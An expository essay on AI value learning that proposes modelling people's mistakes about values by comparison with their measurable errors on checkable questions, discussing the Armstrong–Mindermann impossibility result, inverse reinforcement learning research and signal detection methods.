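# Modelling human mistakes about values by comparison with mistakes on checkable questions

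## What a mistake about values is, and why behaviour alone does not reveal it

Value learning is the part of AI alignment research that tries to build systems which work out what people want from what they say and do. It has to account for things people say and do by mistake. Suppose a woman has had several drinks, and a friend asks her whether the restaurant bill adds up and whether she wants to give away her savings. She says yes to both. The friend can check the bill with a calculator, and if the total is wrong, the woman made a mistake, whatever she thinks about it. The friend can't check her answer about the savings this way. The woman may have said something she will regret in the morning, or the drink may have released a generosity she usually holds back, and she would say yes in either case.

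The question about the bill is a checkable question, meaning that anyone can verify the answer independently of the person who gave it. Other sums are checkable too, as are questions about what happened in a film clip. The question about the savings is a value question, one about what is good, right or wanted, and it has no independent answer key. To call an answer to it mistaken, we need some other standard to compare the answer with. A natural candidate is the person's considered answer, the one she would give under good conditions, for instance sober, rested, informed and with time to think. A mistake about values is then a difference between what she says and her considered answer. Owain Evans uses a similar idea in *Predicting Slow Judgment*, a set of research slides. A slow judgment in his sense takes a long time because the person reasons step by step, examines her own reasoning, runs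 experiments and talks to experts.

This definition includes a decision about which conditions count as good. The online essay *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* asks whether drunken behaviour reveals a person's true values, and answers by asking whether the reader wants it to. If drunk and sober values differ, somebody has to decide how far to accommodate the drunk ones, and will probably decide while sober. Overruling what a person said on the grounds that she really prefers something else also risks paternalism, as *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper on training AI systems from human feedback, concedes about its own method.

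An error model gives the probability of each answer a person might give, for each possible correct or considered answer and each condition (the person's state, the wording of the question, the time allowed and the people present). For bills, one entry could be that drunk people accept a wrong total as right three times in ten (an invented figure). A researcher could measure that entry by asking drunk people to check bills with wrong totals. The matching entry for savings is the probability that a drunk person says "give it away" when her considered answer is "keep it". The researcher can't measure this entry in the same way, because the considered answer does not appear in the data.

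### Why an AI needs a model of mistakes

Predicting people as accurately as possible does not remove the need for an error model, as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano explains in a post for the AI Alignment Forum's sequence on value learning. In what he calls the easy goal inference problem, an AI has unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations. It must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants. The problem is "easy" because it removes every shortage of data and computation, but Christiano thinks it is still wide open.

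Christiano argues that a more accurate model is better in most of machine learning, but that a perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces her errors too, so an AI that acts on it can only imitate her. A perfect imitation of the woman in the restaurant would approve the wrong bill. Imitation may be enough for driving, where people behave roughly rationally and a crude error model is about right, but it is not enough for designing a city, running a company or setting policy, where the hope is that an AI would do better than the people it learned from. To do better, the AI must discard some of what people do and keep the rest. Christiano calls the error model "the main affair" because it determines what the AI discards.

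He also doubts that anyone can write down a model of human mistakes. Human decisions come from interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproductive success, which is not the goal anyone wants an AI to infer. A full description of how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals might be no easier to produce than a full description of human behaviour. Ordinary training can't find such a description either, because it rewards accurate prediction, which doesn't require separating the good part of a decision from the bad part.

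### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this worry into a theorem. Their setting is inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers what an agent is after from how it behaves. They use three objects. A policy, written π, is the complete list of what a person does in every situation. A reward function, R, assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation and represents what the person values. A planner, p, takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality, irrationality and bias. A person is a pair (p, R), and her behaviour is the planner applied to the reward:

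p(R) = π

The observer sees only π. Any pair that satisfies the equation is compatible with the behaviour, and the observer must pick the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π perfectly, so further observation would add nothing.

The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, there is a planner that makes them compatible. The proof uses a planner that returns π no matter what reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

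A case with two options shows how different the compatible pairs can be. The woman can give her savings away or keep them, and she gives them away.

| Planner | Reward for giving | Reward for keeping | What she does | What she wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | gives | to give |
| Anti-rational: takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | gives | to keep |
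| Ignores reward: always gives | 0 | 0 | gives | neither |

The rational planner with reward R and the anti-rational planner with reward −R produce the same actions, because reversing both the planner and the reward cancels out. The planner that ignores reward also produces these actions, whatever numbers are in its reward columns. An AI that believed the top row would help her transfer the money, and one that believed the middle row would try to stop her, though both would have predicted her behaviour perfectly. Within this framework, asking her the next morning does not show which row is right, because saying "I regret it" is also behaviour, and each planner can produce it.

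The same freedom also allows readings that are more plausible than the anti-rational one. Suppose that the woman keeps her savings whenever she is sober and offers them to strangers whenever she is drunk. In one compatible pair, she wants to keep the money and errs when drunk. In another, she wants to give it away and errs when sober, out of caution. In a third, she never errs, and her reward function changes with how much she has drunk. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an informal version of the argument, describes an artificial agent with the same structure. The agent presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then it presses a different button. Pressing the switch could be coercive brain surgery, a release from tiresome social obligations, or a change in what gives the agent pleasure, and the agent's complete program fits all three descriptions.

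An AI that asks people questions is particularly at risk of interpreting their answers as if people never made mistakes. *The overfitting utility problem for value learning AIs* describes an AI that tries to learn whether people value cake or death. People answer "cake" when the question is dull and "death" when it is sufficiently seductive. A utility function that counts the wording of the question as part of the outcome fits both answers without treating either as a mistake.

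Behaviour leaves the reward ambiguous even when the agent is perfectly rational. Doubling all the rewards, or adding a bonus for entering a situation and subtracting it on leaving, does not change what the agent does. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that expert behaviour fixes the reward only up to adjustments of the second kind. These changes are mostly harmless because they leave the best course of action the same. The ambiguity that comes from irrationality, however, can turn the best course of action into the worst. Armstrong and Mindermann quantify this danger with a bound from Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever policy an AI follows without knowing the reward, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the optimum by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

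### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Results of this kind are common in learning theory, and the usual remedy is to prefer simple hypotheses. For example, infinitely many curves fit any finite set of measurements, so scientists favour the smooth ones. Surprisingly, Armstrong and Mindermann show that this remedy fails here.

The complexity of a planner-reward pair is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A short program can compute the policy from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward, so no compatible pair can have a description much shorter than the policy's own. The strange pairs come very close to this minimum. The rational pair has a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else, and a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. The anti-rational pair adds only two minus signs. In the pair whose planner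 ignores reward, the planner is just the policy.

A sensible pair, one that matches human judgements about what counts as a bias, has to contain more. For example, an irrelevant number can pull a person's estimate towards it, a bias called anchoring. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A sensible planner must include how strong that pull is, for which people, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It must also settle cases where human judges disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite differences between American and Indian explanations of the same behaviour, and experiments on choice under risk in which participants disagreed about which answer was rational and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. All this information goes beyond the policy and makes the description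 longer, so a preference for short descriptions counts against the sensible pair.

The claim that sensible pairs are complex is a conjecture, supported by an informal argument. Program length depends on the programming language, and one could contrive a language in which the sensible pair is the shortest of all, so the claim covers only languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. The point about minus signs needs much weaker assumptions. Even if some measure of simplicity did single out the woman's true planner and true reward, reversing both would add almost nothing to the program's length, so an AI relying on simplicity would still be undecided between her values and their exact opposite. Counting running time as well as length does not help, and neither does limiting the complexity of the planner alone or of the reward alone.

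### How people manage it

Every day, people judge which of another person's actions reflect what that person wants and which are mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorem applies to people as well, so people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation. These "normative assumptions" are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They link the point to David Hume's observation that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. *The Specification Trap* (2025) extends the argument to the rankings that people give when they train chatbots. A recorded preference for one reply over another looks the same whether it came from a deep commitment, a passing whim, conformity, a misunderstanding of the options or an attempt to steer the system.

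Evidence from inside a person's head can help reveal what they value, but interpreting it requires an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann give a poker example. Alice, who has a strong hand, calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from her cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his confident play that he has the better hand. These two possible reward functions are exact negatives of each other. If we could see that the procedure in her head computes her odds of winning from her cards and has her call when they are good, we could conclude that she wants the money. But we would first have to know that the quantity we were reading represents her odds of winning, and quantities in the brain are not labelled.

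Another suggestion is to observe how a person's choices change as they learn. A commenter on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes a hungry toddler choosing between a cricket and a cupcake. On the first trial the toddler eats the cricket and cries. By the fiftieth the toddler reliably takes the cupcake and smiles, and it seems fair to conclude that the toddler preferred the cupcake all along. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies this idea mathematically, assuming a learner whose average shortfall per step shrinks to zero over time. An observer who copies the learner's last move can then do almost as well as the learner at finding the best action. Under this assumption, however, no method can guarantee recovering how much the learner values each option, so stronger conclusions need a stronger assumption about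 how the person learns.

The toddler's case is tractable because the modeller assumed that repetition brings people closer to what they want. That assumption seems right for cupcakes but doubtful for cigarettes. It is also little help with decisions people make only once, such as giving away their life savings.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) gives conditions under which an observer can identify the exact preferences of a person who decides imperfectly. This does not contradict the theorem, because the result applies to a narrow setting and assumes most of the structure that Armstrong and Mindermann leave open. The person makes separate yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, and her preferences consist of a trade-off between different types of mistake.

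### Writing the bias down in advance

The most direct response is to supply the missing assumption by hand. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and inconsistency over time, where the standard practice was to treat every departure from optimal choice as random noise. If someone smokes every day while wishing to quit, an algorithm that models mistakes only as random noise will conclude from such a regular habit that the person values smoking, and it may predict the next cigarette very well.

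Evans and colleagues model inconsistency as hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward d days away is multiplied by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures the person's impatience. If k = 1, 110 dollars tomorrow is worth only 55 today, so the person prefers 100 dollars now. But 110 dollars in 31 days is worth about 3.44 today, and 100 dollars in 30 days about 3.23, so she plans to wait for the 110. When the thirtieth day comes, she takes the 100 instead. Evans and colleagues distinguish naive agents, who do not foresee this change of mind, from sophisticated agents, who do.

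The algorithm considers many possible agents, each with its own preferences, beliefs, degree of impatience and level of noise. It computes how probable the observed actions would be for each, and updates by Bayes' rule. The test case is a small grid of streets with restaurants. A naive agent sets off for the vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way and gives in. A sophisticated agent with the same tastes takes a longer route to avoid the shop. In one set of three episodes, the agent went to the donut shop twice and took the long route to the café once. A model that did not allow for inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred donuts. The model of Evans and colleagues gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, because the detour makes little sense for someone who simply prefers donuts.

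The researchers then showed the same episodes to 50 people, and 54 per cent judged that the agent preferred the café. The margin was 7 points either way, which includes an even split, so this is weak evidence that people tend to make that judgement. The other experiments are more persuasive. When participants explained single episodes in their own words, their three leading explanations were the same as the model's. But success here is measured by agreement with human judges, who bring shared assumptions that an AI would lack. Evans and colleagues list finding a different standard as a priority for further work.

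### When the assumed bias is wrong

Specifying a bias in advance helps only if it is the right one. Steinhardt and Evans illustrate this in another post in the value learning sequence. Alice has nine days to write a paper and leaves it until the end. After she spends six days relaxing, an algorithm that allows only for random noise assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper, since a rational person who cared would have started at once. On the ninth day she finishes it. The algorithm then attributes the whole sequence to noise and returns roughly to its initial estimate, having learned almost nothing about her. An algorithm that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

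An algorithm can misread a person's values even when she has no bias in the psychologist's sense. If she walks to a café that has already closed, and the algorithm assumes that she knew the opening hours, it will infer that she likes walks. A model can also predict behaviour well while being wrong about values. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her correctly 99 per cent of the time, and a model that has her goal right but gets a few details wrong could easily score lower. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the problem is more general. The standard noisy-rational model can fit any behaviour, provided that every action has some chance of occurring, but the reward it yields need not be the one the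 person has.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are fairly hopeful about inferring rewards from a slightly wrong model of human behaviour. They prove that a tiny error in the model can in principle produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward, but the proof relies on a bias placed at exactly the actions that the observer recorded. Under a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity, the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so better psychology would steadily improve the inferences. Roughly, the condition is that if an option becomes less likely to be chosen as the reward changes in one direction, it does not become more likely again as the reward changes further in that direction. They found the same pattern in simulations and with human players of a simple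 landing game, though they also give a simple navigation task that violates the condition.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much less hopeful. They object that under Hong and colleagues' measure of distance, two rewards can be close even when they recommend opposite behaviour. Using a measure from 0 to 1 that tracks how rewards rank possible courses of action, they find that even a tiny error in the assumed discount rate removes any guarantee that the inferred reward lies within 0.5 of the true one. Two rewards that far apart are almost unrelated. This is a worst-case result, and they acknowledge that narrowing the range of possible rewards might soften it. Both papers can be right, because Hong and colleagues bound an average under a condition that may or may not hold for real people, while Skalse and Abate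 examine what an observer can guarantee without that condition.

The noisy-rational model has a parameter for how random a person's choices are, and Skalse and Abate report that getting it wrong does not change how the inferred reward ranks courses of action. This result is less reassuring if a person's randomness varies with circumstances. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* argues that it does, because bias and context shape human feedback in structured ways. Its method varies the parameter according to how biased each piece of feedback appears to be, which improved the learned rewards even when bias was detected imperfectly. However, a language model judges which feedback is biased, so the method still depends on a normative assumption, now contained in the language model's judgements.

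Other researchers try to learn the bias from data, which also requires assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions would be enough to learn the rest from data. Their result implies that these assumptions cannot come from behaviour alone, so a modeller needs another basis for them, preferably one that other people can inspect. Mistakes on checkable questions could provide that basis. For example, a modeller can use a calculator to check how several drinks affect a person's arithmetic without first deciding what she wants.

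## Defining mistakes about values by comparison with mistakes on checkable questions

Under this proposal, a researcher measures how people answer checkable questions when they are sober, drunk, hurried or faced with leading wording, and then assumes that their answers to value questions go wrong in similar ways. In the restaurant example, the friend can use the woman's trouble with the bill to judge how far to trust what she says about her savings.

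### The definition

Write t for the true answer to a checkable question, a for the answer a person gives and c for the condition she is in. The error model for checkable questions is a function

e(a | t, c)

which gives the probability that a person in condition c answers a when the truth is t. A researcher can estimate it by counting: if 60 out of 200 drunk people accept a wrong total, that entry is 0.3.

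A value question has no t. The proposal puts the considered answer, v, in its place and reuses the same function, with a correction:

P(a | v, c) ∝ e(a | v, c) × m(a, v, c)

The sign ∝ means that one rescales the products to add up to 1 across the possible answers. The factor m is the value-specific difference, the part of the error on value questions that errors on checkable questions do not predict. If m is 1 everywhere, errors carry over exactly from checkable questions to value questions. The formula gives the probability of each mistake about values in each condition.

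Geoffrey Irving's post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), on supervising AI systems, represents people in much the same way, as a map from questions to probability distributions over answers. It separates noise, which a machine can correct for by asking often enough, from systematic error. The function e mixes the two. A three-in-ten chance that a drunk person accepts a wrong bill could mean that each person guesses afresh every time, in which case asking again would help, or that three drunk people in ten misread the bill in the same way however often anyone asks.

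Before applying the function from checkable questions to value questions, a modeller has to match the questions in format and difficulty. People are right about 7 + 5 far more often than about 17 × 24, so a figure for accuracy when drunk means little unless we know what the questions were. Format is easy to match, since both kinds of question can have yes/no answers, but difficulty is harder because nobody can use an error rate to measure how difficult a value question is. Hesitation and how often a person contradicts herself when asked again might serve as proxies.

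The modeller must also decide which circumstances belong to the condition and which belong to the question. Stuart Armstrong's post *Normative assumptions* notes that nobody is shocked when a person prefers cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch. The time of day changes what the person wants, and neither answer is a mistake. Armstrong then imagines three versions of the anchoring experiment. In the first, the standard version, buyers hear a random number. In the second, the seller insults or compliments them instead. In the third, the seller does the same, but everyone knows that the exchange will be broadcast to the world. He expects the offers to shift in all three, but he would call the shift a bias in the first, perfectly rational in the third, and something in between in the second.

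Checkable questions alone do not settle cases like these. An insult may well make people worse at sums. An error model that listed "insulted" as a condition would then discount the lower offer, although refusing to enrich a rude seller could be the buyer's considered answer. The modeller can avoid this by treating "What would you pay?" and "What would you pay someone who has just insulted you?" as two questions, each with its own considered answer. Armstrong's older post *Goal completion* suggests a way to tell which treatment is right. In its example, a pilot unconsciously accelerates harder while Wagner is playing. Before the flight, an AI offers to tell him, for a small price, what music is coming up. If he really wants to fly faster to Wagner, the information would help him plan, so he should want it. If he has no interest in the information, the music is probably affecting him in a way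 he would not endorse.

The formula also assumes that a considered answer exists. Christiano thinks the answer from cognitive science is much more likely to be "Your question wasn't well defined" than a person's real values. If the woman would still give different answers about her savings on different days when rested and well informed, then v is at best a spread of answers, and comparing her drunk answer with any one of them would overstate how mistaken she was.

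### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that a person answers 90 per cent of checkable yes/no questions correctly when sober and 60 per cent when drunk. Suppose also that she is equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no, and that her errors carry over exactly to value questions, so m is 1. She says that she wants to give away her savings.

If her considered answer is to give them away, the probability that she says so when sober is 0.9. If her considered answer is to keep them, the probability that she mistakenly says to give them away when sober is 0.1. Her sober statement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9, which means it is 9 times as probable if her considered answer is to give them away as it is if her considered answer is to keep them. When she is drunk, the ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

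Bayes' rule multiplies the listener's prior odds on the hypothesis by the likelihood ratio. A listener who thought the two considered answers equally likely starts at odds of 1 to 1. A statement from a sober speaker moves the odds to 9 to 1, a probability of 90 per cent, and one from a drunk speaker moves them to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60 per cent.

These results equal her accuracy only because the listener started out undecided. Few people want to give away their savings, so her friend might reasonably start with a 5 per cent probability that she does, which is odds of 1 to 19. A sober statement raises that to about 32 per cent, and a drunk one to about 7 per cent. The friend should doubt her in either case, but the sober statement is a good reason to ask again, while the drunk one hardly changes the probability.

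The size of the discount therefore depends on accuracy. At 50 per cent accuracy, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the answer carries no information. Below 50 per cent, the answer is evidence for the opposite answer. Impairments rarely reduce accuracy that far, but questions worded to mislead can.

### Three strengths of the claim

The example relied on errors carrying over exactly, which is more than some versions of the proposal claim.

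At its weakest, the claim is that conditions which are bad for answers to checkable questions are also bad for answers to value questions. This lets a listener rank answers. If the woman says "keep" when sober and "give" when drunk, the listener should lean towards "keep". The claim doesn't determine how far to lean, and it provides no number for a drunk answer when there is no sober one to compare it with. Even this weak claim could be false, since a shy person might be worse at sums after two drinks but franker about wanting to leave her job.

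A far stronger claim is that the errors have the same size and direction, so that m is always 1. Only this claim justifies the figures of 90 and 60 per cent. Direction matters because two people with the same overall accuracy can err differently. Suppose drink makes people agreeable, so that they say yes to 80 per cent of the questions whose true answer is yes and to 60 per cent of those whose true answer is no. With equal numbers of each kind, they are still right 60 per cent of the time. But a "yes" from them has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3, while a "no" has a ratio of 0.4/0.2, or 2. A listener who was undecided beforehand should therefore be 57 per cent confident in a "yes" and 67 per cent confident in a "no". If drink has the same effect on answers to value questions, a drunk person's refusal to give away their savings deserves more trust than an offer to do so.

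The intermediate claim is that errors on checkable questions are a good starting point, so only the difference between the two kinds of error needs modelling. The claim is attractive because this difference may be smaller or simpler than all of human error, which Christiano doubts anyone can write down. For yes/no questions with errors equally likely in both directions, m becomes a single number that multiplies the odds that the answer matches the considered answer. The table shows what an undecided listener should believe after one answer, for three values of m.

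| Condition | m = ½ | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | 82% | 90% | 95% |
| Drunk | 43% | 60% | 75% |

If m is between ½ and 2 in each condition, a sober answer is always stronger evidence than a drunk one, but a drunk answer may be moderately informative or slightly misleading. Without some limit on m, the claim is empty, because some choice of m can reconcile any set of answers with any set of considered answers. If m were 1/81, the sober likelihood ratio of 9 would become 1/9, so the woman would usually want the opposite of what she says, and no list of her answers about values could rule this out.

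There is some reason to expect the difference to vary with the kind of mistake. A figure such as "60 per cent right when drunk" combines several kinds. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) separates three of them. Its simulated agent may briefly confuse its goal with a similar one, plan only a few steps ahead, or carry out an action it did not intend. In one task, the agent stacks lettered blocks to spell "pear" but builds "paer". In another, it crosses a maze to reach a gem and uses up a key that it will need later.

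The researchers compared their model's inferences about the agent's goal with the judgements of people who watched the same moves. In the maze, the two correlated at 0.87 across 18 observers, higher than for any model that left out a kind of mistake. When the agent locked itself out by wasting its key, the observers became sure which gem it wanted. A standard model that allowed only for noisy actions shifted its inference towards a different gem, the one the agent could still reach. For simple slips, though, the models without short-sighted planning did slightly better. These results measure agreement with human observers, so they show how people interpret mistakes but not how often people make them.

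The same division suggests which errors most plausibly carry over from checkable questions to questions about values. If drink makes people press the wrong button, it should do so whatever the question is about. If it stops them thinking three steps ahead, it should affect a decision about savings at least as much as a puzzle with keys. But if drink changes how much someone cares about next month, their answers to sums won't show it, so m has to include this part of the error.

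### How known goals narrow the possibilities

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's planner from her reward. Checkable questions can avoid this problem because, if she is trying to answer correctly, we know her reward in advance. It is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

With the reward fixed, her answers help identify her planner. If she were anti-rational, she would get nearly every easy sum wrong, but she gets nine in ten right. Her answers also change when the correct answers change, which rules out a planner that ignores reward. That leaves a planner that usually finds the right answer when she is sober and does so less often when she is drunk. The proposal then assumes that she uses the same planner on value questions, so her answer about her savings is evidence about her reward.

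The rocket pilot example in *Goal completion* shows that a mistake is easier to diagnose when the goal is known. The pilot is trying to dock at a space station, and on each move there is a 5 per cent chance that the engine delivers less acceleration than he asks for. He speeds up when he should be braking. If we know that he wants to dock, his next few moves reveal what went wrong. If he pressed the wrong control, he will try to undo the effect at once. If he is overconfident, he will carry on with a plan that would have been ideal for a perfect engine and correct desperately at the end. If we don't know that he wants to dock, another possible explanation is that he does not want to dock at all.

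Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, turned the strategy into an algorithm and tested it on simulated agents. The agents moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly, while others looked only a few moves ahead, misjudged the risk of slipping sideways, or valued nearby rewards too highly. The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate an agent's planning, using the agent's behaviour on 7,000 grids with known rewards. They then used the network to infer the rewards on 1,000 further grids.

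The researchers scored each method by how much reward a perfect planner would collect using the inferred rewards. Learning from known rewards earned 89.5 per cent of the maximum on average. The same network earned 79.7 per cent when trained on the assumption that agents are noisily rational, and 67.0 per cent when trained on the assumption that they are perfectly rational. A variant that was given no known rewards, but started from the assumption that agents are nearly rational, earned 86.4 per cent. Without that starting assumption, the score fell to 2.6 per cent, roughly what one would expect from the impossibility result.

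Shah and colleagues nevertheless call their findings mixed. For agents that were both noisy and overconfident, learning from known goals scored lower than assuming noisy rationality (79.2 against 84.1 per cent). The neural network also planned less accurately than an exact planning method, scoring 86.9 per cent against 98.1 on perfectly rational agents. They judge that this loss outweighs the gain from learning the bias. The loss matters less for the proposal about checkable questions, which needs a table of error rates and no general-purpose planner.

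A more serious limitation is that the experiment shows what a learner could gain if errors carried over, but doesn't test whether they do. The simulation guaranteed carry-over, because each agent planned in the same way on grids with known rewards as on grids with unknown rewards. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments. They call this assumption very strong, since people probably have different rules of thumb for different tasks. Two random grids are much more alike than a restaurant bill and a decision about one's savings.

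Even on checkable questions, we have to assume what the person's goal is. A commenter on *Normative assumptions* points out that someone who loses money through a series of inconsistent trades could be perfectly rational if she enjoys making them. Similarly, the woman in the restaurant may find it funny to approve a wrong bill, or may not care. Paying people for correct answers makes these readings less likely. Few people would object to assuming that someone wants to get a sum right when money depends on it, so checkable questions are a good place to begin.

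### An assumption that evidence cannot establish

The impossibility result still holds when the planner is reused. A person who tries to be right about sums but tries to be wrong about her own wishes would give the same answers as a person who tries to be right about both but has the opposite wishes. The carry-over assumption rules out the first person, which observing their answers could not do, so it is a normative assumption in Armstrong's sense.

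Rohin Shah's survey *Future directions for ambitious value learning* (2018) collects assumptions of this kind. Besides assumptions about particular biases and the planner's internal structure, Shah lists some that relate behaviour to preferences. An AI could assume that regret is bad, that what people say should mostly agree with what they do, or that lying about values is similar to lying about facts. Armstrong proposed the assumption about lying in *Using lying to detect human values*. It has the same form as carry-over, but concerns lies instead of drink and leading questions.

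Shah declines to say how feasible any of these approaches is. He notes that anyone who adds an assumption about mistakes accepts the risk that it is wrong and hopes that a slightly wrong assumption will still lead to a good outcome. He also does not think an AI can avoid choosing an assumption by remaining uncertain about what people value. Once it has learned all it can, it would average over the remaining possibilities and pursue the average as if it were a single goal. In the savings example, an AI that acts on a 60 per cent probability relies on the carry-over assumption as much as one that is certain.

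Armstrong raises a difficulty for any plan to detect and discount unreliable statements. When people label statements in a database as lies or half-truths, their labels are also human statements. If people can mislead when they talk about their values, they can also mislead when they label, and if different people do the labelling, they only judge the speakers' biases by their own.

Checkable questions remove part of this problem, because the labels can come from a calculator. People still have to judge which conditions count as good and whether errors carry over from facts to values. Armstrong accepts that everything people train an AI on comes down to human answers, but argues that some of those answers are better to build on than others. The proposal does well by that standard, because people have to agree on only a few general statements, such as that being drunk is a bad state in which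 to decide about one's savings. Those statements then apply to thousands of answers that nobody has to judge one by one.

Experiments can still bear on the assumption. Researchers could find, for example, that drunk people depart from their own sober answers about values as often as their rate of arithmetic mistakes would predict. That would support carry-over for anyone who already treats the sober answers as the standard. But someone who believes that people reveal their true wishes when drunk could accept the same results and conclude that sober people are mistaken just as often.

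### Earlier uses of the comparison

The philosopher John Rawls compared moral judgements with other judgements long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) he looked for principles that would account for the considered judgements of competent people. He listed the conditions a judgement must meet to qualify, such as that the judge has looked into the facts carefully and does not stand to gain from the verdict. In section 9 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he set aside judgements that people make hesitantly, or when they are upset or frightened. He said these criteria are not arbitrary, because they resemble the criteria for considered judgements of any kind. He also presumed that the person has the ability, opportunity and desire to reach a correct decision, which is close to assuming that someone doing a sum wants to get it right.

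Rawls's claim matches the weakest version of the proposal. He holds that the same circumstances spoil both kinds of judgement, but does not say that they spoil them equally. He leaves out the bad judgements, whereas an error model would keep them and give them less weight. He also allows a person to revise considered judgements after comparing them with general principles.

*Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), by the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, comes closer to a method of measurement. Welfare economics usually judges what is good for people by what they choose, which goes wrong when they choose by mistake. Kőszegi and Rabin use people's mistaken beliefs about objective events to recover their preferences from their choices. An example from Shah and colleagues shows why this can work. A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it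 to take two weeks, and finishes too late. Judged by these choices alone, the student may seem not to have cared about the deadline. But the time the paper takes can be checked, so a willingness to bet on finishing within two weeks would reveal the student's false belief. The late start would then be compatible with caring a great deal about the deadline.

This approach requires a weaker assumption than the carry-over assumption. It corrects a belief that an outsider can check and leaves the student's wishes unchanged, whereas the proposal about checkable questions uses errors about facts to predict errors about the wishes themselves.

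The share of mistakes about values that comes from false beliefs depends on how people form their values. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that people value many things only because they expect them to lead to other things they value. In his formula, the value a person places on an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the difference she believes it makes to everything else she cares about. His example is someone who values smoking because she falsely believes it hardly affects her health.

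Suppose, using invented numbers, that the pleasure of smoking is worth 10 to her and serious illness is worth −100. If she believes that smoking raises her risk of illness by 1 percentage point, she will value smoking at 10 − 1 = 9 and say that she wants to smoke. If the true increase is 20 points, smoking is worth 10 − 20 = −10, and she would say that she doesn't want to smoke if she knew this. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should help her to smoke. Her answer is still a mistake on the definition used here, because a considered answer has to be informed.

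If a few drinks make someone underestimate the health risks of smoking, that error carries into her answer about smoking, and a researcher can find the whole mistake by asking her a checkable question about those risks. If the drinks instead change how much she minds being ill, so that the value she gives to illness goes from −100 to −40, she could answer every question about health correctly and still give a different answer about smoking. That change is part of the value-specific difference, and someone has to decide whether to call it a mistake.

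## Answers given when drunk or short of sleep

Drunkenness and lack of sleep are good conditions to model first because most people already discount what a drunk friend tells them, and researchers can measure alcohol with a breathalyser and sleep loss with a clock. But an impairment can alter an answer in three ways, and a listener should respond differently to each.

Alcohol may add random error to what the woman in the restaurant says about her savings, and her friend can allow for that by asking again. It may make her lean towards a default answer, such as agreeing with whatever people suggest, so that her "no" deserves more trust than her "yes". Or it may make her care less about next month and more about the people at the table, in which case her answer may accurately report what she wants tonight.

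### Separating random error from a lean

Psychologists use signal detection theory, a method for analysing decisions made under uncertainty, to separate random error from a lean towards one answer. It needs two figures. The hit rate is the share of correct bills that the woman accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong bills that she accepts. They give two measures:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

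c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well she tells correct bills from wrong ones, and is 0 for someone who guesses. Response bias, c, measures how much she favours one answer regardless of the bill, and is negative if she favours accepting. Alcohol researchers often report both. *Alcohol affects the emotional modulation of cognitive control* reports them for people who had to press a button when they saw some faces and hold back when they saw others.

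The figures in this table are invented.

| Effect of the drink | Accepts correct bills | Accepts wrong bills | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (sober) | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Adds random error | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Makes her agreeable | 97% | 25% | 2.56 | −0.60 |
| Changes what she cares about | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |

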